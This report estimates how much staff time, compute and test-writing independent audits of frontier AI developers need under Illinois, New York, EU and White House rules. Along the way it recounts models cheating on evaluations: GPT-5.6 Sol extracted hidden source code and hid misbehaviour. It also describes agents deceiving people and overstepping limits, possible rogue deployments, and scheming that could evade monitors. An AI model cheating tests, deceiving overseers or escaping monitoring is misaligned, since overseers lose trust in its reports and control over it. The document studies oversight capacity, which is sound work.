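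Commercial competition is a reason to expect more clusters of releases. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the lead on its capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks, changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. A company that has just lost the lead has a strong incentive to release its next model quickly, and would be reluctant to wait a month for an evaluator who was busy with a competitor. A report on "the most capable model" that took two months to write would, on average, appear after another company had taken the lead.

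### What triggers an audit under each rule

The Illinois act requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's main section, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result.

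The work in each audit will depend partly on how many models the company releases. The section that the auditor checks requires a transparency report for every new or substantially modified frontier model. If a company released 11 models in a year, the auditor would have 11 reports to review, along with the risk assessments behind them. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. Each company's framework must describe how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, so developers will have some control over how much there is to audit.

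All companies that already qualify will become subject to the requirement on the same day, so auditors could have a lot of work in the first year. But the act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. It only requires a company to hire the auditor each year and publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, so some of the first reports might not appear until 2029.

A federal law could also replace the state requirement. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule that it designates as equivalent, if the rule includes independent audits at least as strict as the state's. Proposals in Congress and California to license auditors would affect who may do audits more than how many audits there are.

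**New York's RAISE Act does not require audits.** Accounts of the act differ because the legislature rewrote it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's summary, described a requirement for an independent audit every year. In July 2026, Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that New York required a single audit, when a developer became large enough for the law to apply. The final text contains neither requirement. It replaces the earlier article with one that does not require audits, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also lists third-party audits among the provisions left out of the final act. California's SB 53 does not require annual audits either, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

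New York may still create some demand for audits indirectly. A large developer has to state in its transparency report for each new model how far outside evaluators were involved, and a developer that used none would look bad next to a competitor that did. If a company fails to follow its own framework, the attorney general can also seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A cautious company might pay for an audit to find such failures before the state does. But these penalties are tiny for companies this size, so the effect on reputation probably matters more.

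The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories with models above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold to prepare a report on each model before releasing it and to update the report when the risks change, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Signatories must also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model in addition to their own testing, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. This requirement covers model evaluations, not compliance audits.

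Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) sets out two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if it has already shown that the model is as safe as one that has been through the process. This could cover many of the smaller updates in the table, though companies will be tempted to stretch it to models that look similar on benchmarks but may behave differently when run as agents. The second exception applies if the company cannot secure a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts, so the requirement weakens when evaluators are scarce. If every group were booked up in August, a company that had made a reasonable attempt to secure one could release a model on 1 September without any outside testing and still comply with the code.

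The White House accord has no legal force and does not specify how often a company's outside auditor or evaluator must report. Either one short review or a permanent embedded team like METR's at Anthropic would arguably satisfy it. If all six companies arranged one assessment a year, the accord would produce six a year.

AISI's suggestion to test again when a model overtakes the previous best is another possible trigger. The lead changed hands 17 times in 28 months, or about seven times a year. Assessments would be triggered at least that often, because a company can also beat its own record. That is still far fewer than the number of releases, and the assessments would go to the models most likely to have new dangerous abilities. However, this trigger could miss a model that is dangerous in one field, such as biology, but doesn't lead on a general index.

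| Trigger | Rule that uses it | Assessments per year |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year for each large developer | Illinois, from 2028 | 5 to 10 |
| Each release by the five main developers | None | About 25 |
| Each release by the four of them that signed the EU's safety chapter | EU code | About 21, or 10 to 11 if half are exempt |
| Each change of lead on Epoch's index | None, though close to AISI's suggestion | About 7 |
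| No schedule | White House accord | 6 if each signatory chose a yearly assessment |

The EU figure leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI. At two releases a year each, they would add six evaluations before any exemptions.

Adding up the rows of the table would overstate the workload, because one piece of work can meet more than one rule. An auditor that Anthropic hired to comply with Illinois's law could also be the company's outside partner under the accord. The EU code overlaps less with the other rules, because a model evaluation would not meet Illinois's requirement. If the EU's exemptions removed half the evaluations and Illinois's law were already in force, the five main developers would need about 15 assessments a year, made up of five compliance audits and about ten model evaluations. METR alone published assessments at about that rate in 2026, but some were much smaller than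 a compliance audit.

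## Staff and time that one assessment takes

Of the recent frontier developer assessments with published staffing, the smallest took one person three weeks, or about 0.07 staff-years. The largest is METR's work inside Anthropic, where a team of six will use about six staff-years a year if its members do nothing else. Hardly anyone has carried out a full compliance audit, so the best guide to the staff time one would take is the staff time and scope of these other assessments.

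Evaluation groups usually publish their findings and often what the company let them see, but they rarely report how many people did the work. METR's list of updates gives the staffing of two exercises that tested companies' internal monitoring, and thezvi quotes the terms that OpenAI and Apollo published for OpenAI's embedded pilots. The table lists these with the other main engagements, and a dash marks an unknown figure.

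| Assessment | People | Time | Access | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo and AISI test Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | Under a week | Model before release | – |
| METR tests GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | – | – | Two versions of the model, with raw reasoning | Public summary, approved by OpenAI |
| METR tests Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | – | – | – | Public summary |
| METR reviews Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | – | Published 67 and 83 days after the report | – | Two public reviews |
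| METR tests Anthropic's monitoring, March 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | Some internal monitoring and security systems | Public post |
| METR and Redwood test OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | 2 | 3 weeks | Internal monitoring system | Public post |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | 3 | 6 days on site, plus analysis elsewhere | OpenAI's material on the attack | Public report |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | – | Covered February and March 2026, published 19 May | Internal models and non-public information at four companies | One public report and four private ones |
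| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | 6 | Ongoing | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Public assessments, with narrow redactions |
| Apollo inside OpenAI, announced November 2026 | 6 | 4 months | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two public reports |
| Transluce inside OpenAI, announced November 2026 | – | 6 weeks | Selected models and alignment tests | Nothing public on internal-only models |
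| METR inside OpenAI, announced November 2026 | – | – | One large training run | – |
| Goodfire inside OpenAI, announced November 2026 | – | – | Model internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The March exercise at Anthropic took 15 person-days and the October exercise at OpenAI took 30, if everyone worked on nothing else. Apollo's pilot comes to about 450 person-days, and METR's team at Anthropic would use about as many in its first four months. These figures assume about 225 working days in a staff-year.

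### Testing one model before release

Evaluators who test a model before release usually have it for days. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, reviewed published evaluation reports and found that access ranged from less than a week to more than 20 business days. Some outside evaluators got access only after release. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

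Testing windows are short mainly because of the release date. Apollo Research argued in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that each day of testing delays the launch, because evaluators need the final version of the model or something close to it. Longer windows also take more of the developer's staff time, since employees have to set up secure access, supervise it and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues note that the employees who know how to do this may not have the time.

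Three evaluators would spend 15 person-days on an assessment with a one-week window and 60 on one with a 20-business-day window. The team size is a guess, and these figures exclude the work of building the tests, which may take many more person-days.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows what access evaluators can get for a test of this size. METR (2026) used the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and could read the model's raw reasoning. By Charnock and colleagues' definition, this is still black-box access, because the evaluators could question the model and read its output but not look at its internal workings. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire that METR had written for the Frontier Risk Report.

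METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these results robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based mostly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

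More evaluators would probably not have fixed the measurement, because METR's tasks were too short for the model and too easy to cheat on. METR also looked less closely at whether the model would misbehave than at what it could do, and more evaluators would probably not have filled that gap. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents in which the model cheated and hid its misbehaviour, and METR found it reassuring that the company had caught them. METR was more worried about a future model with fewer such incidents, since that model might have learned to evade detection. It wrote that traditional pre-release tests cannot rule this out because they lack the necessary access to internal systems.

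Apollo Research tested the same model for deception, scheming and sabotage. It found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier OpenAI models or pre-release versions. Two groups spent time on this one release, and neither checked whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework.

Some tests are quick because evaluators can rely on a longer, earlier one. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI also answered a checklist of assurances about the model, according to METR (2025). METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out in November 2025, METR mainly had to check that it was an incremental improvement. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which was on trend,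 and found no changes in design or training that mattered for those risks. Relying on the earlier work would have been little use for a model that broke the trend.

METR also measured Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Grok 4 in the summer of 2025. Running a standard set of tasks on one more model evidently takes little staff time. Investigating a strange result takes longer, and evaluators have little time to do it before a release. METR published its summary on Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released the model.

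### Reviewing what a developer wrote about itself

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. Its first review covered the argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, and Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

These reports have since become long. Anthropic's report of 14 August 2026 ran to 186 pages and covered February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR published its review of the section on misaligned models 67 days after the report, on 20 October, and its review of the section on automated research after 83 days, on 5 November. If two people gave half their time to the first review, it took about 47 person-days, or a fifth of a staff-year. METR may also have had drafts before August,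 as it did in 2025.

By 5 November Anthropic had released at least three more models: Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The review was still useful, since much of a company's safety process changes more slowly than its models. But a customer who wanted to know about the model then on sale would have been reading an outside opinion based on evidence from July or earlier.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of one of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests for this had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A reviewer can spot this weakness in a few days by reading carefully, but finding out whether the 16 employees were right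 would mean interviewing them or watching them work with the model.

A reviewer is also unlikely to find a problem that the company has missed. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous use, which led it to revise an earlier judgement about chemical and biological weapons. METR's reviews were unlikely to catch the gap because they dealt with sabotage and automated research. An auditor who sampled the filter's records every quarter might have found it, but only if the audit covered that filter.

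### Investigating one incident or one system

The two monitoring exercises took little staff time because each covered a single system, and both found new vulnerabilities. One person could do about 15 three-week exercises like the one at Anthropic in a year, or fewer after allowing time to write up results and negotiate access.

The Hugging Face investigators had much more to review, in at most 18 person-days on site. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending ten seconds on each would need about 24 working days to look at them all once, which helps explain why the investigators gave so much of the analysis to AI agents.

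That effort gave the public an outside account of what the agents did and METR's view of why, which was that they had mainly been trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. The investigators did not try to establish whether OpenAI's controls were adequate in general, or whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere in the company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI and alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Spending eighteen person-days on each incident would take 1,440 person-days, or more than six staff-years. Most were probably much smaller than the Hugging Face attack, but someone would have to look at them to find out.

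An investigator with six days on site also needs employees to explain the records. According to thezvi, OpenAI later fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders, which could make the next investigation take longer.

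### Assessing four companies at once

METR's Frontier Risk Report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR published it on 19 May, at least seven weeks after that period, and has not said how many people worked on it. If five to ten people worked on it for three months, it took about 1.3 to 2.5 staff-years, or 0.3 to 0.6 for each company. That would be much less staff time per company than Apollo's pilot at OpenAI took, but the report covered a broader question in less depth.

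METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It noted that earlier projects lacked the breadth of analysis and depth of access to support such a conclusion without more caveats.

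METR could check some of the evidence behind this much more thoroughly than the rest. It tested the models itself, with benchmarks and challenge tasks. It also collected incidents from public documents and from what companies told it privately, and found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power, but that finding depends on how well the companies detect such incidents and how willing they are to report them.

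METR also had to know whether it could trust the reasoning that models write down, since monitors rely on it. It ran its own experiments on how misleading that reasoning can be, but it relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models to make the reasoning look readable. Checking those statements would have meant examining training data at four companies, which could easily have multiplied the staff time.

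The report also used evidence from the three-week exercise at Anthropic. METR did not do a similar exercise at OpenAI until the autumn, so the evidence on monitoring was deeper for Anthropic than for the other companies. The report did not cover xAI, and it examined agents acting against human intentions, not whether the four companies had kept to their safety frameworks.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists another risk assessment dated August to October 2026. That suggests an interval of about six months, which is reasonable given how quickly METR expected its conclusions to go out of date. Some of the work also carries over from one assessment to the next, as OpenAI's updated questionnaire showed in June.

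### Working inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for a few categories such as customer data.

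According to the news site Infobae, only the named team of six works under the agreement, and it cannot share this work with other METR staff, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but METR cannot lend the team an extra specialist for a week or apply what the team learns to assessments of OpenAI. METR's 8 to 14 assessors are therefore less flexible than a single pool of the same size.

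Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who said that six people could not audit a frontier lab, argued that employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents. He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with risk reviews, training records and incident reports while it also designs its own evaluations. He has seen security auditors find real problems in the areas they had time to reach, and in Global Security Mag he described what they presented about the rest as "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

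Krell's description fits a team that tries to read everything. METR's team has some advantages over a newcomer because it had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in the past year. It can also choose what to investigate and publish without Anthropic's permission. A team of six could study a few questions closely for months and list the ones it had not examined. It would need to publish that list, because readers will tend to assume that people with employee-level access have examined everything.

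Because customer data is excluded, the team cannot read real conversations to see whether a filter against weapons questions is working. That kind of check might have caught the eleven-month gap. The team can still look at how Anthropic tests the filter and what happens when someone reports a failure.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November 2026, divides the work among four groups. Apollo, which has the most clearly defined task, will have six people spend four months testing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. That is about 110 person-days per claim, roughly two to seven times what three people would spend on a whole pre-release test.

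The extra time lets evaluators gather evidence that a finished model cannot provide. In July, Apollo argued that a scheming model could escape detection in a final test if it schemed selectively and its reasoning was hard to interpret. Signs of scheming might be visible halfway through training and gone by the end. Apollo proposed examining intermediate versions of the model, the training data and the developer's decisions during training. The decisions matter because a developer that sees alarming reasoning may respond by adding nicer-looking examples to the training data. Each fix may be sensible, but after enough of them the model may only have learned to look safe. In the pilot, Apollo will receive selected intermediate versions, relevant training data and records of OpenAI's interventions during training.

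Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Apollo will presumably spend some of the 450 person-days confirming what employees have already explained.

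METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where it will look for failures that the company's own tests may have missed. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as an example. A careful study of one training run could find a serious problem in that run, but it can't show how often such problems occur across the company.

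Transluce's six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests would take 60 to 150 person-days if it assigned two to five people. The follow-up planned for early 2027 comes closer to an audit than anything in the first phase, because it is also meant to cover how the test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire will use its tools to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. In thezvi's view, this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and it probably shouldn't count as auditing capacity.

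Critics object most that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi calls the primary function of an evaluator. The work on Apollo's four claims resembles an audit, since outsiders will test claims that OpenAI has made about its models. But OpenAI could pass on all four and still have released a model without completing a step that its framework requires.

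Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews essential because employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

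Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who recently left OpenAI, said that during his last week there, outside auditors were negotiating with the company over small improvements in access and scope. Negotiation takes up the time of the evaluation group's senior staff, who are usually the people experienced enough to lead an assessment. Headcounts don't include this time, which could be a large part of the work on a six-week engagement.

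### Assurance levels and the cost of a compliance audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which offer a way to compare these engagements by how much a reader can rely on them. At the lowest level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the company. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce co-wrote the paper, so some of the people proposing the standard would also do the audits.

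They recommend AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, as the baseline for frontier AI in general. They think the leading companies should aim to reach AAL-2 soon, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are still out of reach for technical and organisational reasons. The matching engagements and staff time in the table are estimates based on the figures above.

| Level | What auditors need | Closest engagements so far | Staff time for one company or model |
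|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on the company's account | Pre-release tests, reviews of risk reports | 15 to 60 person-days |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements, a view of the whole company | Frontier Risk Report, METR inside Anthropic | From 0.3 staff-years to 6 a year |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across the company's systems and processes | None | Unknown |
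| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | None | Unknown |

The range for AAL-2 is wide because the Frontier Risk Report and METR's team at Anthropic each meet only part of its description. The Frontier Risk Report took a company-wide view but accepted some important statements from the companies. The team at Anthropic has far better access, but it is too early to know how much of the company the team will cover. Apollo's pilot goes as deep as AAL-2 probably requires, but on a narrow set of questions.

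These engagements are also narrower than the audits Brundage and colleagues want, which would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. METR and Apollo work mostly on unintended behaviour. An audit of all four areas would also need biosecurity and information security specialists, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations form consortia or subcontract where they lack expertise.

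They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They would combine periodic deep assessments of slow-changing areas, such as governance, with reviews after major events and automated monitoring of fast-changing ones. A single figure for one audit understates the work, because someone has to be available between audits.

A plain compliance audit of the kind Illinois will require could take less work than an AAL-2 assessment. This estimate uses invented inputs. It assumes that a framework contains 30 commitments an auditor can check, and that each takes three person-days of reading records and interviewing staff. It also assumes five person-days to check each release's transparency report, and 30 for planning, writing and negotiating redactions. A company with four releases a year would need 140 person-days, or about 0.6 staff-years. Anthropic, with 11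 releases, would need 175, or about 0.8. The first real audits will probably take longer because nobody has a procedure for them yet.

Those figures also hold only if the auditor can trust the records. If a company states in its framework that its monitors catch misbehaving agents, and its files contain an internal test in which they did, checking the file might take three days. METR and Redwood spent 30 person-days testing monitors from inside OpenAI, and Apollo has set aside about 110 person-days for a single claim about training.

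## Compute and test-building costs

Auditors who test a model have to pay to run it, and someone has to write the tests. An auditor who only compares records with commitments, as Illinois will require, needs little computing or test-writing, but checking whether a company's claims about its model are true may take a lot of both. Auditors have to pay to run tests again for every new model. They can reuse the tests themselves, but lately models have become too capable for existing tests within months.

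### The cost of running a test

AI companies charge by the *token*, a chunk of text about the size of a short word, both for what a model reads and for what it writes. The bill for a set of tests is:

Cost = number of tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators have a model attempt each task six times, since it may succeed once and fail the next time. Six attempts at each of the 228 tasks in METR's suite would total 1,368, but METR gives a total of about 1,000, presumably because it sets some tasks aside for preparation.

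Tokens per attempt depend on the length of the task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a rough scale: a task that takes a person a minute costs an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's task costs millions, and a week's work costs billions. Suppose that the average attempt takes 10 million. For the price, Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, reports an AISI figure of about $80 for a 100-million-token attempt by Claude Opus 4.6, or $0.80 per million tokens. One model's run through the suite would then cost:

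1,000 attempts × 10 million tokens × $0.80 per million tokens = $8,000

If a staff-year costs $600,000, that is three days of one evaluator's time. The price is well below typical list prices for top models. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, has a list price of $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Running an agent can cost much less than list price because the agent rereads the record of its own work at every step, and companies charge far less for text that a model has recently processed.

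The result is very sensitive to the other inputs. If the average attempt took 100 million tokens, the bill would be $80,000. Bowley puts the price of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at five times that of Opus 4.6, which would raise the bill to $400,000, the cost of about 150 days of an evaluator's time.

Evaluators can save money by stopping attempts early, but they may then underestimate the model. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after 10 million tokens or more. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks that the most capable recent models could complete 80% of the time, from about two hours to 14. An auditor who used the lower limit could wrongly conclude that a model was below a danger threshold. Even at the higher limit, AISI paid an average of about $10 per attempt and never more than $60.

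OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report their token budget and costs. If a model's score is still improving when the budget runs out, OpenAI recommends reporting that score as a lower bound.

### Published bills

Hardly any evaluation group publishes its computing bills, so the best evidence comes from benchmark projects. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. The attempts used 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 each, so the tasks were much smaller than the ones assumed above. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times, to get statistically credible results, would cost $320,000. It also estimates that one run of PaperBench, in which an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about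 $9,500.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of a much harder test, a set of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt, so a full run could cost at most $20,400 per model. The run with GPT-6 Astra cost roughly $20,000 because the model solved only two problems and used up its budget on the others. Epoch AI then retried the problems with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts the model solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

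At the prices Epoch AI lists, the successful attempts cost at most about $5,400 altogether. More than 97% of the money went on attempts that produced no proof. Safety evaluators should expect something similar, since they often want to show that a model *can't* do something dangerous. One success, costing a few hundred dollars, shows that the model can do it, but a failure shows only that it couldn't with that budget and set-up, so the evaluators have to decide when to stop paying.

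These bills are also growing. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined Epoch AI's records of token use with historical prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Newer models are bigger and write much more reasoning before they answer, which more than offsets the cheaper tokens. Auditors mostly face the rising cost because they have to test the new models.

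The range of 3 to 18 is wide and based on little data. The study's frontier group has only five to seven models on each of its three benchmarks, and the study leaves out the newest agent benchmarks, which Gundlach and colleagues call prohibitively expensive. The difference matters a lot for planning, because after two years an $8,000 bill would be $72,000 at the low end and $2.6 million at the high end.

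The five main developers release roughly 25 models a year, and testing them all at $80,000 each would already cost $2 million. That fits the estimate in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, that thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year.

### Free tokens and what comes with them

METR mostly doesn't pay these bills, because AI companies give it "significant free tokens", which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

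A theft gives some idea of how much these tokens are worth. METR (2026) reported in August that an attacker had found one of its agents on an exposed website, asked the agent for its key to a developer's models, and used the key for three weeks. The stolen usage was worth about $600,000, although the developer had given METR the credits for free. METR failed to notice partly because its own evaluations often use huge numbers of tokens. A year of use at the thief's rate would cost about $10 million, more than METR spent on everything in 2024. METR's own use may well be lower, but even at half that rate, the free tokens would be worth about as much as METR asked donors to give each of its main workstreams for 2026.

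A developer could stop giving an evaluator free compute credits after a critical report. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR as saying that companies had given it compute credits and some non-public access, but that it did not yet have formal arrangements and access commitments. METR now has enough money to buy a good deal of computing itself, so losing the credits would hurt but probably wouldn't stop its work on released models.

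Losing access would be worse, because money can't easily replace it. Any customer can pay to use a released model, but companies don't normally sell access to an unreleased one, or to its raw reasoning. METR got such access to GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR wrote that the review hadn't changed any of its conclusions, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. It told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

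Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly compensated. An evaluator that charged developers enough could buy its own tokens, but it would then depend on them for income and still need them to grant access.

Developers also retire old models, which makes it harder to compare one year's audit with the next. When METR (2026) released its new task suite in January, it measured only 14 of the 33 models that had scores on the old one. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available.

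### Why evaluators keep needing new tests

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50% success. This requires some tasks that are too hard for the model, because if it solves nearly all of them, there are too few failures to locate that point.

The January update increased the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But METR's next progress report, which covered December to February, already described the larger suite as "nearly saturated". In May METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

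The shortage of long tasks mattered in June, when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often for METR to get a robust estimate. Discarding the attempts in which the model had cheated left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. A suite with many more long tasks could have made up for the lost data. Cheating had also inflated an earlier estimate. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4's estimated time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about six after human reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating.

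Long tasks are hard to write because the writer has to come up with a project in which later steps depend on earlier ones, and then write a program that scores the result automatically without giving the model a way to cheat. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR's published tasks often needed repairs. In the January update it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on.

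Evaluators also have to find out how long each task takes a person. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It presumably has to pay those who fail too.

The cost of this human baseline rises in proportion to the length of the task. Epoch AI's FrontierMath competition offered $150 per participant and $10,000 in prizes for 4.5 hours of solving maths problems. If 25 people took part, a number chosen only for illustration, that comes to about $120 per person per hour. At that rate, timing three people costs $360 for a one-hour task and $14,400 for a 40-hour task, which also takes a full working week from each person. METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks with an eight-hour limit, needed 71 attempts by experts. That could be up to 568 hours of work, or about $68,000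 at the same rate, whereas Hugging Face puts the computing cost of one pass by a model at $140 to $840.

METR has avoided most of this expense for its longest tasks. It measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with six in the old suite, and used estimates for the others. A long time horizon therefore depends heavily on these estimates, which could easily be wrong by a large factor.

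Tests can also stop being useful because the answers get out. Nobody had published a solution to any of Epoch AI's 68 problems when it chose them in August 2026. By 29 October, 17 had been solved, according to Epoch AI (2026), and later models may learn those solutions in training. Epoch AI can leave out the solved problems when it tests such models, but the test gets smaller each time. Keeping many of its tasks private helps METR, but whenever it tests an open-weight model, it has to find a provider that won't store them.

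### Costs that several audits can share

Suppose an evaluation group wanted 60 new tasks of 40 hours each and timed three people on every one. That would take 7,200 hours of expert work, or about four staff-years, and cost $864,000 at $120 an hour. This is too much to spend on a single audit. But if the tasks stayed useful for six months, the group could use them to test the 12 or so models that the five main developers release in that time. The cost would then be $72,000 per model, close to the $80,000 it might cost to run the tests.

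| Cost | When it comes up | Can audits share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for a test run | Every model | Only if evaluators share full results |
| Setting up access | Every developer, and again for many models | Mostly not |
| Checking attempts for cheating | Every model | The tools, but not the checking |
| Writing tasks | When models outgrow the old ones or answers leak | Yes |
| Human baselines | Once per new task | Yes |
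| Running older models on a new suite | Every new suite | Yes |

The work repeated for every model takes time as well as money. METR's 1,000 attempts should in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Staff have to set up access and learn how the model behaves. Then they restart failed runs, and several reviewers check suspicious successes. Automated review can do part of that checking.

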